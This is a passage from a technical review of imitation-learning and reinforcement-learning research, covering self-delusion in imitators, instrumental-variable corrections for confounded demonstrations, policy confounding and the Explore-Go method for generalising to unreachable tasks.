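For the deluded imitator, each further failure triples the odds in favour of the box that failed. If both imitators copy the expert's probabilities, the deluded one has a 70% chance of returning to box 1 after one failure, and the other has a 30% chance. A more reliable signal would prevent this. If it were correct 95% of the time, the deluded imitator's odds of box 1 against box 2 after one failure would be 9:19, so it would favour box 2.

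Ortega and colleagues ran a similar test with five slot-machine arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of imitator. In one run, the deluded imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although it paid out only five times. In the other two, it settled once on a wrong arm and once on the best arm. The imitator that learned only from the payouts ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three of its runs.

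They apply the same reasoning to language models. Text from the user is an observation, but text the model produced earlier in the conversation is its own action. A model that treats both alike may take its own earlier sentence as evidence that the sentence is true. They illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to its first, wrong answer about the menu. They expect the effect to be small when the observations are informative, and report no experiment with a language model.

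Their remedy resembles DAgger in that an expert, who knows the context, corrects the imitator's own runs. DAgger is meant to address visitation shift, which matters less as the imitator's predictions improve. Their remedy is meant to address self-delusion, which remains even if the imitator predicts the expert's recorded actions perfectly.

Ortega and colleagues regarded training from recordings alone as an open problem. Once the imitator's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer shows what would have followed. Another recording that begins with the imitator's action may come from a different context.

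### When a memory and an expert are enough

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ask whether an imitator with a memory can eventually do as well as the expert. Some early mistakes are unavoidable, because the imitator doesn't know the context at first. They therefore look at the average gap per step as episodes get longer:

$$\text{gap}(\pi, T) = \frac{1}{T}\left[J(\pi^E) - J(\pi)\right]$$

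Here $J$ is the total reward over $T$ steps and $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. Fifty wasted steps matter much less in an episode of 10,000 steps than in one of 100, provided the imitator can recover from them.

For an imitator that can query the expert, they prove that the gap in very long episodes is at most

$$H\,\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains late in an episode, measured in the situations the imitator reaches. $H$ limits how much harm one mistake can do, as $u$ did in the analysis of DAgger. Methods such as GAIL, which train the imitator in the environment without querying the expert, have a similar bound without $H$.

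The gap disappears only if the history eventually reveals everything about the context that affects the expert's results. The imitator's policy class must also contain a policy whose error falls to zero as the history grows, and the algorithm must find that policy. Finally, $H$ must not grow with episode length. A robot that injures a patient's shoulder while finding out that the shoulder hurts doesn't meet this last condition.

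Offline cloning has a much weaker guarantee, which adds up the errors from every step instead of counting only those that remain. Swamy and colleagues give the example of an agent walking along a cliff, which falls at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$ and then earns nothing more. Its error rate approaches zero, but it has only a 1% chance of still being on the cliff after 99 steps. Their calculation also counts falls by an agent that has already fallen, so the average loss grows without limit, which is impossible with bounded rewards. The example still shows that an imitator can lose nearly all of the reward while its error on the expert's states goes to zero.

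A policy with memory that is cloned from offline data can also learn to repeat its own last action, like the car that kept braking. An expert who knows the context acts consistently, so in the training data the last action predicts the next one.

Swamy and colleagues varied the noise in the five-arm problem and ran two imitators for 2,000 steps. Both calculated their estimates from the true probabilities, so neither was limited by training data. The one that ignored its own choices matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The other matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, and a tiny change in the noise could change the outcome. In one setting where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right only a fifth of the time. It succeeded over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, since the expert's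 choices were then weaker evidence.

They also trained neural networks to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. In HalfCheetah, the expert knew a target speed that changed between episodes, and the imitator could see only whether it was above or below that speed. In Ant, the target stayed hidden from the imitator for the first 200 steps. With 25 demonstrations, giving the clone the last five time steps of history made its average performance worse. DAgger's performance did not drop so sharply, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

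### Inferring the context without querying the expert

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to avoid self-delusion when the expert is no longer available. In the paper's example, drivers who have heard an ice warning slow down even where they can't see any ice. A self-driving car trained on recordings of these drivers might infer from its own high speed that the road is free of ice.

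Their method works as follows:

1. The imitator acts in the environment without knowing the context and records what happens.
2. One neural network learns to estimate the context from these runs, and another uses the estimate to predict the next state.
3. The first network estimates the context of each recorded expert episode.
4. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state and the estimated context.
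5. In use, the imitator updates its estimate after each step and acts on it.

The first step prevents the delusion. The imitator acts without access to the context, so its actions contain no information about the context beyond what the environment has already revealed. The network can therefore learn about the context only from how the environment responds.

Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can be enough under the very strong assumption that every episode is infinitely long and contains every action in every state infinitely often. The imitator can then learn from each episode how the environment behaved in that context and what the expert did there. It can compare its own experience with the recorded episodes and copy the expert from those where the environment behaved in the same way. A consistent expert breaks this assumption because it never takes some actions.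 And if the context affects only the reward, the environment behaves the same way in every episode, so the imitator can't tell which episodes share its context.

In the five-arm problem, the method came close to the correct form of imitation, while an ordinary clone with memory showed the full delusion. Vuorio and colleagues also tested three simulated control tasks. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the controls for the left and right engines were sometimes swapped, and only the expert had access to when this happened. In the other two, HalfCheetah and Ant, the expert received the exact target speed or destination, while the imitator received only noisy hints.

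The method clearly beat ordinary cloning in all three tasks. It matched DAgger in two and came close in Ant, where an imitator may set off in the wrong direction and benefits from an expert's help in recovering. GAIL beat ordinary cloning only in LunarLander. A trained expert policy supplied unlimited new demonstrations, which made these tests easier in one respect.

### Instrumental variables

Some confounders change during an episode, and the expert may not know about them either. The main example in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) is a pilot trying to fly a drone in a straight line on a windy day. A gust pushes the drone left and continues into the next step, so in the recordings being on the left coincides with moving further left, even though the pilot was steering right.

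A simple version shows how much this can distort the result. Let $s_t$ be the drone's distance from the line and $a_t$ its recorded sideways movement, so that $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$. The pilot tries to correct half the distance at each step, and each gust $u_t$ affects two movements in a row:

$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}$$

The gusts are independent and have variance 1. However long the recording, a clone that fits the movement to the position will find a slope of −0.25 instead of −0.5, and so correct only a quarter of the distance, because the gust $u_{t-1}$ influenced both movement and position. In the same wind, the clone's typical distance from the line (the standard deviation) is 2.8, compared with 2 for the pilot.

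An instrumental variable, such as which of two equally skilled doctors happens to be on duty, can remove this kind of error. Suppose one doctor treats 70% of her patients and the other treats 30%. If 64% of the first doctor's patients recover and 60% of the second doctor's do, the 4-point difference comes from treating 40 more patients in every hundred. If treatment helps everyone equally, it raises the chance of recovery by $4/40$, or 10 percentage points. The unrecorded severity of the illness doesn't distort this estimate, since both doctors see the same mix of patients.

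In general, an instrument has to meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the hidden confounder.
- It influences the input whose effect we want to know.
- It influences the outcome only through that input.

For the drone, the input is the current position, the outcome is the current movement, and the instrument is the previous position. The corrected slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t-1}, a_t)}{\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t-1}, s_t)} = \frac{-1.5}{3} = -0.5$$

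which is what the pilot was trying to do.

The previous position is independent of the gust $u_{t-1}$ because the drone was already there when the gust began. If gusts lasted three steps instead of two, the same gust would already have affected the previous position, and the imitator would have to use an earlier position. The method also requires that the previous position help predict the current one, and that the pilot respond only to the current position. Swamy and colleagues also assume that the noise is added to the intended action. Without that assumption, the data give only a range of possible answers.

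Past states can serve as instruments only if the confounder fades over time, so they don't work for a context that stays fixed for the whole episode. For example, if a patient's shoulder hurts from the first step, the pain could have influenced every state that might serve as an instrument.

### Two algorithms for noisy demonstrations

Real policies are rarely linear, so Swamy and colleagues developed two methods for neural networks. DoubIL, which needs a simulator, first trains a policy by ordinary behavioural cloning and uses it to simulate a new next state from each recorded state. It then trains a second policy to predict the recorded next action from the simulated state. The gusts that affect the simulated state differ from those that affected the recorded action, so the misleading link disappears.

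ResiduIL needs only the recordings. One network learns to predict, from the previous state, how far the imitator's next action will differ from the recorded one. The imitator adjusts its policy until the network can no longer predict these differences.

For both methods, the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$c\,\kappa\,\varepsilon\,T^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the remaining training error, $c$ depends on the shape of the noise, and $\kappa$ measures how weak the instrument is. The longer the noise lasts, the further back the imitator has to look for an instrument, and the larger $\kappa$ becomes. $T$ is squared because these methods don't correct for visitation shift.

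Swamy and colleagues added artificial noise to LunarLander, HalfCheetah and Ant. Both methods matched the expert's intended actions better than cloning did. In HalfCheetah and Ant, they came close to the expert's performance with enough data. Comparing either method's policy with a cloned policy can also reveal whether a dataset contains such noise. In the drone example, the clone's slope differs from the corrected slope by 0.25, the average effect of the gust per unit of distance from the line. With little data, however, the two policies may differ for other reasons.

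### Hidden context and noise together

An airline's pricing staff may know about seasonal demand but not about the fuel costs that will later change the ticket price. If the records contain neither, an imitator has to infer the demand and remove the influence of the fuel costs. Shao and colleagues combine the two approaches to do both. They assume that the unknown influence, such as that of fuel costs, is noise added to the expert's action, and that noise from $k$ or more steps ago is independent of the current noise.

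Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate the most recent $k$ steps of an episode from everything that came before them. It then trains a policy to choose actions from these generated histories. The older part of the history contains clues to the season, while the generated part no longer contains the particular noise that affected the recorded action. The shortfall in reward is at most

$$T^2(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$$

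where $\nu$ plays the same role as $\kappa$, and $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's knowledge the history fails to reveal. More data can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. The bound is also very loose. With 500 steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, a $\delta$ of only 0.001 gives $2 \times 0.001 \times 500^2 = 500$, which is all the reward there is.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on simulated ticket pricing with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. Ordinary cloning earned little more than a random policy, and adding a memory didn't help. ResiduIL, which removes the noise but ignores the season, did better, and DML-IL did best. Its advantage over ResiduIL almost disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps. The hidden demand changed about every 30 steps, so a history that ended 20 steps earlier contained little information about it. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robots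 with changing target speeds.

The imitator's developer has to know $k$, or at least an upper limit on it, and generally can't confirm the value from the recordings. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't suit every field, and single out healthcare, where confounders often don't simply add to the action.

### Noisy measurements of what the expert knew

Sometimes the data contain an imperfect measurement of the hidden variable, such as wheel slip as a sign of how icy the road is. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* proposes not to use this measurement when choosing actions, because its meaning may change when someone recalibrates a sensor or moves the system to another vehicle. The measurement serves only to correct the training. For each state $s$, the paper's target policy picks the action that the expert would most often take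 if someone placed it in that state:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_u P(u)\,P(\text{expert takes } a \,|\, s, u)$$

Here $u$ is the hidden variable. An ordinary clone would weight each $u$ by how often it occurs in the recordings when the state is $s$, $P(u|s)$, instead of by how often it occurs overall, $P(u)$.

Suppose 30% of the road is icy, and an expert driver stopping from low speed brakes gently on ice and firmly elsewhere. The expert slows down on ice, so two thirds of the low-speed recordings might come from icy stretches. A clone would therefore always brake gently at low speed. But an imitator that can't detect ice has no reason to slow down there, so only 30% of its own low-speed driving would be on ice. The target policy would therefore brake firmly at low speed, as the expert would in the other 70% of cases.

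This policy differs from the expert as rarely as possible, but it does not account for how harmful each difference is. Firm braking on ice may be far more dangerous than gentle braking on a dry road. The policy also ignores any evidence of ice in the current state.

The paper's algorithm, CausIL, estimates the target by solving equations that involve the recorded states, measurements and actions. It assumes that once the hidden variable is known, the recorded states contain no further information about the measurement. It also assumes that the previous state influences the action only through the current state and the hidden variable.

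Tagor and colleagues extended the graphical criterion to long tasks without inferring the hidden variable. Their algorithms, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, use a causal diagram to choose the imitator's inputs and then apply inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain the expert's behaviour. Both did much better than earlier causal methods on long tasks and sometimes outperformed the expert, while imitators that ignored the causal structure failed to learn anything useful.

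### Changes in the mix of contexts

The theorem for imitators with a memory assumes that each hidden context is as common in deployment as in the demonstrations. Querying the expert should still help if this mix changes. When the imitator trains where it will be deployed, the expert's answers reflect the contexts that occur there. GAIL and similar methods lack this protection because they compare the imitator's behaviour with demonstrations recorded under the old mix.

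Vuorio and colleagues' method should also tolerate some shift, since it learns what to do in each context instead of an average over contexts. A wrong initial guess matters only until the environment provides enough evidence. If the imitator expects a 70/30 split between two contexts and the true split is 30/70, its initial odds are wrong by a factor of about 5.4. With a signal that is correct 75% of the time, each result changes the odds by a factor of 3, so two correct results would more than make up for the error. This works only if the demonstrations include every context the imitator will face and the environment's responses reveal which one is present. Vuorio and colleagues didn't test such a shift.

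Swamy and colleagues' instrumental-variable methods can tolerate a change in the noise. If the wind is calmer than in the recordings, the imitator should fly straighter than the recorded pilot did. It should match a pilot flying in the new wind if the recordings cover all the states it reaches. DML-IL is more vulnerable to such a change because it relies on the average over the recorded contexts whenever the history is uninformative.

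CausIL's target policy stays the same when only the measurements change, but it can change with how often each hidden state occurs. If ice covered 60% of the road instead of 30%, the right target at low speed would switch from firm to gentle braking, but a policy trained on the old recordings would still brake firmly. The paper's introduction claims robustness to changes in the distribution of hidden states, but the formula for the target contains that distribution.

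Swamy, Vuorio, Shao and their colleagues tested their methods only in simulation, and CausIL's tests used partly simulated hospital records from the PhysioNet 2019 challenge. None of the tests used a physical robot or recorded driving. Vuorio and colleagues leave real-world tests to future work and note that they did not try to reduce the amount of data their method needs, which would limit its use outside a simulator.

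## 2023 to 2024: why training on reachable tasks may help with unreachable ones

An agent in Four Rooms doesn't have to infer a hidden context, but it can still fail in new tasks. Agents trained with methods that keep exploring throughout training, such as EDE, fail less often. This is easy to explain if the agent could have reached the new situation during training. It is less clear why exploring one set of layouts should help with layouts the agent could never have entered.

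### Turning contexts into starting states

To separate these two cases, Weltevrede and colleagues first simplify the contextual MDP. Let $\phi(s)$ be what the agent observes in state $s$, and suppose it contains everything about the context that affects rewards and transitions:

$$R(s,a) = R(\phi(s),a), \qquad P(\phi(s')|s,a) = P(\phi(s')|\phi(s),a)$$

The context stays fixed during an episode, so the first observation must already contain this information. We can then treat the observations as the states of a single ordinary MDP. In Four Rooms, each state of this MDP is a complete image, with the agent's position and direction, the goal and the doorways. The rules for moving and for earning rewards are the same in every episode, and the context only determines the first image. With $n$ equally common training contexts, the distribution of starting states is

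$$\hat p(\hat s_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \hat p(\hat s_0|c)$$

The tasks are as difficult as before. But no action can move a doorway or the goal, so this large MDP splits into separate parts, one for each combination of doorways and goal. Hallak and colleagues saw this split as a reason to keep a separate model for each context. Here it is useful because it shows which states an agent can reach from its training tasks.

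The rewriting doesn't work if the observation omits information needed to choose the right action. In Tennenholtz and colleagues' grid, the recorded row and column don't show where the goal is, so the right action for the same observation may differ between episodes.

### Reachable states

A state is reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of leading to it from the starting state of at least one training task. A task is reachable if its starting state is reachable. The set of reachable states depends on the training tasks, not on the agent's behaviour, so an agent that never explores has the same reachable states as one that explores everything.

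A Four Rooms task is reachable only if its doorways and goal both match those of the same training task. The agent's starting position and direction can differ, because the agent can walk and turn.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this distinction with a small version of the grid. Each room has 3 by 3 cells, so there are 40 floor cells including the four doorways. The agent can stand on any of the 39 cells without the goal and face in four directions, so it can reach 156 states in each training task, but its best route passes through only a few of them. If each doorway can be in three places and the goal in any of the 36 room cells, there are $3^4 \times 36 = 2{,}916$ combinations. The study's 40 training tasks therefore cover at most 1.4% of them.

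### Why reachable tasks are the easy case

Suppose a policy takes an optimal action in every reachable state. It then solves every reachable task as well as possible, for the following reasons:

1. The new task starts in a reachable state $s_0$, so some sequence of actions leads there from a training start with probability $p > 0$.
2. If further actions lead from $s_0$ to another state $s$ with probability $q > 0$, performing both sequences in a row leads from the training start to $s$ with probability at least $pq > 0$. So $s$ is reachable too.
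3. The agent therefore meets only reachable states during the new task, and it acts optimally in all of them.

The proof assumes that the observation contains everything relevant about the context and that rewards and transitions stay the same between training and testing. It also requires the policy to be optimal in every reachable state. A policy that is optimal in 99% of them can still fail a new task if its route passes through the remaining 1%. A neural network may not be able to achieve exact optimality over a large number of states, but Weltevrede and colleagues still expect more varied training data to help.

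They also admit that "generalisation" may not be the best word here, since an agent that only memorised the right action for each reachable state would perform perfectly. One example is the small grid that Jiang and colleagues used to motivate EDE, where the agent stores its values in a table.

An agent with only one task and one starting state doesn't need this extra learning, because it gets the highest possible return once it acts optimally along its own route.

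### Policy confounding

Reinforcement learning agents often don't act optimally in all reachable states, because they visit few of them late in training. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that visiting so few states can create misleading correlations, and calls this problem policy confounding. In the paper's example, a robot fetches coffee from a machine and makes copies in a printer room. The shortest way to the coffee avoids the printer room, so the robot normally goes there only to make copies. When the direct corridor is blocked, the robot takes the longer way through the printer room and returns with copies instead of coffee.

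They also built a simple test called Key2Door, where an agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, uses a version in which the agent observes its location and whether it has the key. It starts near the key, at location 2, and opens the door from location 6. An agent that moves at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6, compared with 99.9% for an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time. The second agent's network can therefore ignore the key and choose actions based on location alone. If the agent then starts at location 6 without the key, it tries to open the door.

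The state "location 6 without the key" is reachable, but a good policy almost never visits it.

Suau and colleagues define the problem in terms of a representation $\Phi(s)$, the part of the observed information that the network uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \ne R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the corresponding probabilities of the next representation differ. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy visits. For the right side, imagine that someone puts the agent into any state with the same $\Phi(s)$, including states that the policy never visits. If $\Phi$ contains only the location, moving right at location 6 earns the reward whenever the agent follows the best policy. If someone puts it there, the reward depends on whether it has the key.

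Their Theorem 1 concerns representations that leave out variables. Take a smallest set of variables that is enough to predict rewards and transitions in every state, and suppose that a proper subset of it is enough in the states that $\pi$ visits. Then $\pi$ confounds the subset. If it didn't, the subset would make correct predictions in every state, and the original set wouldn't have been the smallest.

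Besides Key2Door, Suau and colleagues used two other environments:

- In Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later go to the goal of that colour. If it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can forget the signal and rely on its location. In the test, ice makes it slip from one path to the other.
- In Diversion, the agent always observes its row and column. Its best route stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row. In the test, an obstacle forces it into the bottom row.

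They trained PPO and DQN ten times each. In all three environments, PPO's test return rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on a route. DQN still did well in the tests long after it had found the best policy. It learns from a replay buffer of past steps, which still contained experience from its earlier policies. When they reduced the buffer in Frozen T-Maze from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN's test performance also fell.

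Acting randomly 10% of the time prevented this decline even with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing 20% of the actions with random ones solved the problem in Frozen T-Maze but not in Key2Door. That may be because even completely random movement leaves a strong link between the agent's location and the key, as the 83.2% shows.

Suau and colleagues also tested how much PPO's policy relied on the signal in Frozen T-Maze. They swapped the signal's colour in otherwise identical observations and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the end of the maze, but this effect later disappeared because the agent had stopped using the signal there.

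The 2025 paper offers an explanation for PPO's failure. Algorithms of this type make an action more or less likely depending on its estimated worth. If they used the raw Q-value, moving right without the key would count as 0 and so wouldn't change the policy. Most use the advantage instead, which subtracts the average value of the situation as the network represents it. These are the values for moving right at location 6 when the representation contains only the location:

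| | Q-value | Advantage, random policy | Advantage, policy that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

With advantages, a rare mistake has a large effect on the policy and a routine success has hardly any. But most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of experience, so a batch of only routine successes can still change the policy a lot. Suau suspected that this was why PPO with rescaling failed the Key2Door test. Without rescaling, PPO did well in the tests of all three environments. Suau stresses that advantages don't guarantee a correct representation, and draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

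### How this differs from a missing confounder

The observations in Key2Door include everything relevant, unlike the nurse's recordings. The agent's policy creates the link between location and key, and the network then stops using the key. The agent can therefore break the link by behaving differently. Suau similarly notes that in research on confounded imitation, the learner doesn't help create the misleading correlation.

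The car that kept braking is an intermediate case. A policy created the misleading link there too, but it was the human driver's policy, not the car's own. The car can reach new situations by driving differently, but it needs the driver to tell it what to do in them.

### From reachable to unreachable tasks

Visiting more states can directly correct a wrong rule about location 6, but it can't do this for an unreachable task, because the agent never practises in any of that task's states. Weltevrede and colleagues exclude environments where an agent can move from an unreachable state into a reachable one. If the agent stored its values in a table, exploration wouldn't help, because nothing would update the entries for unreachable states. Any benefit must come from how a neural network handles similar inputs.

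In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) use the cross-shaped grid to explain how training on reachable tasks could help with unreachable ones. Each training task has its own background colour and starting arm, and the agent can move directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next.

In the blue task, which starts at the top, the best route pairs blue only with "down", but the other arms add the other three directions. Over all four colours, the counts are:

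| | Best routes only | All reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of colour and correct action | 4 | 16 |
| Pairs that a rule based on colour gets right | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs that a rule based on position gets right | 4 | 16 |

On the best routes, both rules fit perfectly, so the data don't favour the position rule. If all 16 pairs are equally common, knowing the colour doesn't improve the 1 in 4 chance of guessing the right action.

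Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO on the four tasks 100 times, for 50,000 steps each, and tested it from the same four starting points on a white background. PPO didn't consistently reach the goal in these tests. A policy based on position would have solved all four test tasks, while one that always took the same action on white would have solved only one.

A second version of PPO, which started its training episodes from explored states, learned more slowly but did significantly better on white. Weltevrede and colleagues speculate that it did better because it trained on a wider range of states.

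### Data augmentation without a designer

They compare the effect to data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples. A developer might recolour or mirror a picture of a cat and keep the label "cat", so that a classifier learns to ignore colour and which way the cat faces. Pomerleau's shifted road images are another example.

In the cross, the agent can reach the top arm in all four tasks. The images from that arm differ in colour, but "down" is correct in all of them, so they work like recoloured copies of the same example. The agent learns from the rewards that the same action is right each time, so nobody has to decide in advance that colour is irrelevant. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore expect the most benefit from training on many different states that share the same best action.

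This makes it more likely that the network will ignore colour, but doesn't guarantee it. The network receives each cell's colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. On a white background all three are high, which never happens with the training colours. A network could choose its action from the agent's position when at most two of the background's numbers are high, and always move up when all three are. It would act optimally in all reachable states but fail three of the four white tasks. The 2024 paper acknowledges that even an agent that acts correctly in every reachable state can do arbitrarily badly in unreachable tasks.

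### Links that exploration can't break

Sometimes exploration doesn't even remove the misleading link from the training data. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with the goal visible at one end. The background is blue or red, and the goal is on the left or the right, which makes four possible tasks. The agent trains on two of them:

| Task | Background | Goal | Correct action in every reachable state |
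|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Blue | Left | Left |
| Training 2 | Red | Right | Right |
| Test 1 | Blue | Right | None of its states are reachable |
| Test 2 | Red | Left | None of its states are reachable |

Wherever the agent goes in the blue training task, the correct action is "left". A policy that chooses by colour is therefore optimal in every reachable state, yet it moves away from the goal in both test tasks. Colour predicts the action perfectly in two of the six possible pairs of training tasks drawn from the four, so even a random choice could cause this failure.

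Exploration worked in the cross because the correct action changed from place to place within each task. In the corridor, the correct action never changes within a task, so only another training task could break the link.

Four Rooms can have a less obvious version of this problem. If no two training tasks have the same doorways, the doorways identify the goal in every reachable state. A network could learn the goal's location for each doorway pattern and ignore the goal shown in the image. It could then find the best route from any cell in any training layout but couldn't locate the goal in a new layout.

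### A guarantee under strict assumptions

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for a special case. They train new networks to copy a trained agent's policy and average the networks' outputs. They assume that the new tasks are transformed versions of the training tasks, for example rotated ones, and that the transformations don't change the best action. The training tasks contain only some of the transformations.

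For infinitely many, infinitely wide networks, a transformation $g$ then changes the average output $\bar f$ by at most

$$|\bar f(x) - \bar f(gx)| \le \kappa\, C(x)$$

Here $C(x)$ doesn't depend on $g$, and $\kappa$ measures how far a transformation can be from the nearest one in training. One example is a robot arm whose shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the goal. With training positions every 90 degrees, a new position is at most 45 degrees from the nearest, and $\kappa = 2\sin(22.5°) \approx 0.77$. With positions every 45 degrees, $\kappa$ falls to about 0.39. To turn this into a bound on the return, the proof also assumes that the policy and the environment respond smoothly to small changes.

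The guarantee doesn't cover the white background. It holds only for transformations that preserve the sum of the squared input values, and that sum is three times as large for a white background as for a blue one. In experiments where the guarantee's assumptions didn't hold, copying the policy on more varied states still improved generalisation.

### Testing the idea with more varied replay

In their 2023 study, Weltevrede and colleagues directly compared exploration's effects on reachable and unreachable tasks. They trained DQN on 40 Four Rooms tasks for 500,000 steps, with 100 runs for each setting. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to 1%, over 50,000 steps in the shortest schedule and over the whole of training in the longest. The replay buffer kept every step, so more exploration always meant more varied training data.

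They used two sets of 40 test tasks. The reachable ones had the doorways and goals of the training tasks but different starting positions and directions. The unreachable ones were these same tasks with doorway patterns that didn't occur in training.

The training return was much the same under all five schedules. But the longer the agent explored, the larger the share of reachable states where its policy was optimal, and the better it did on both test sets. The improvement on reachable tasks is unsurprising, since those tasks start in a sample of the reachable states. The improvement on unreachable tasks is more informative, because the proof about reachable states gives no reason to expect it.

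In a second experiment, training continued for a million steps. With ordinary sampling from the buffer, test performance began to fall after 500,000 steps, when exploration had ended and repetitive experience made up a growing share of the data. Weltevrede and colleagues then sampled each state-action pair in the buffer equally often, however often the agent had experienced it. Test performance kept improving and ended higher on both test sets, although the training return was slightly lower. This supports the idea that the mix of training data matters, since a rare state has little influence if the agent seldom replays it.

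They also looked for the part of the network responsible for the improvement. The network had three convolutional layers, which process the image, followed by four fully connected layers. They froze the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, replaced the rest with a single new layer, and trained that layer only on data from the best routes. The shortened network soon recovered the original agent's performance, including on the test tasks. It did better on those tasks when the frozen layers came from an agent that had explored for longer. When they froze only the convolutional layers, the network didn't recover in this way.

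So the first fully connected layer appears to have learned a description of the grid that also works in new layouts, and narrow training of the final layer didn't destroy it. Weltevrede and colleagues contrast their finding with Jiang and colleagues' view that exploration also helps in ways unrelated to representations. The two are compatible because reachable tasks don't require a better representation, as the agent with a table shows.

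The unreachable tasks in this study were close to the training tasks. Only the doorways were new, and each goal was in a place where the agent had already seen a goal. The study also didn't measure how accurate the agent's value estimates were in the additional states, which later experiments suggest also matters.

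## 2024 to 2026: starting training episodes from explored states

In the cross-shaped grid, PPO performed better with the new background colour when its training episodes began from explored states. Weltevrede and colleagues call this method Explore-Go. The method has changed little since June 2024, but they have revised their explanation of it twice, each time alongside results that the previous explanation didn't predict.

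### How Explore-Go works

Explore-Go changes only the way the agent collects experience during training:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a number $k$ at random between 0 and a fixed limit $K$.
2. For $k$ steps, an exploration policy controls the agent. It ignores the task's reward and looks for unfamiliar states.
3. The algorithm treats the state the agent has reached as the start of the episode. If the agent has a memory, the algorithm clears it.
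4. The main policy takes over and acts as it would in any other training episode, including its usual exploration.
5. The learning algorithm trains the main policy only on the steps after the takeover.

In tests, Explore-Go's main policy acts from the first step, whereas ExpGen explores during the test. The name Explore-Go reverses that of Go-Explore, an earlier method in which the agent jumps to a novel state and explores from there.

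In Four Rooms, exploration changes only the agent's position and direction, so each new start belongs to a reachable task. Randomising the number of exploration steps matters because a fixed number could leave the agent at a similar distance from its original start each time.

Unlike EDE, which needs an off-policy algorithm, Explore-Go also works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO. It changes only where episodes begin, so the current policy still chooses every action that PPO trains on. In effect, PPO solves the same problem with a wider range of starting states.

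The main drawback is that the policy doesn't learn from the exploration steps, which are discarded. With $K = 50$, the agent explores for 25 steps per episode on average. If it then needs 20 steps to reach the goal, it learns from only 20 of every 45 steps. PPO may also need a second agent that learns to explore, although this agent can train on the discarded steps.

### June 2024: more reachable states

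In their June 2024 paper, Weltevrede and colleagues argued that agents should train on as many reachable states as possible. Results in the cross environment supported this, but that environment is tiny and was designed to illustrate the point, so they also tried Explore-Go on the 16 Procgen games.

They trained PPO with and without Explore-Go under the usual protocol and tested both on 100 levels drawn from the full range. They counted all the test levels as unreachable because Procgen levels vary so much. Random actions wouldn't have taken the agent far, so they trained an exploring agent with random network distillation, in which one network is trained to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar images, and the exploring agent is rewarded for finding them. Each exploration phase lasted up to 200 steps.

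In 11 games, Explore-Go made no significant difference to test scores. It looked slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja, and better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot. With only five runs per game, these apparent differences are weak evidence of any general effect.

In the three games where Explore-Go looked better, other objects move by themselves, so an agent can meet quite different states without moving much. Weltevrede and colleagues suspected that their exploring agent did not explore well in the other games. If so, Explore-Go would have discarded experience there without getting useful new starting states. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that extra states don't help much in Procgen. The later papers contain no Procgen results.

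### October 2024: more reachable tasks

If the number of states determined how well an agent generalises, an agent that explored more than Explore-Go should generalise better. *Training on more Reachable Tasks for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing Explore-Go with temporally equalised exploration (TEE), the part of EDE that gives each parallel worker its own exploration rate, fixed throughout training.

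They used DQN with ten workers in a small version of Four Rooms. Worker $i$, numbered from 0 to 9, took a random action with probability

$$\varepsilon_i = \left(\frac{i}{9}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value they chose, the first worker never acted at random, the second did 80% of the time, and the last always did, so nine of the ten workers acted mostly at random. Explore-Go also used random actions, but only in its opening phase of up to 60 steps. Both agents trained on 40 tasks and were tested on 120 reachable and 120 unreachable tasks, over 50 runs.

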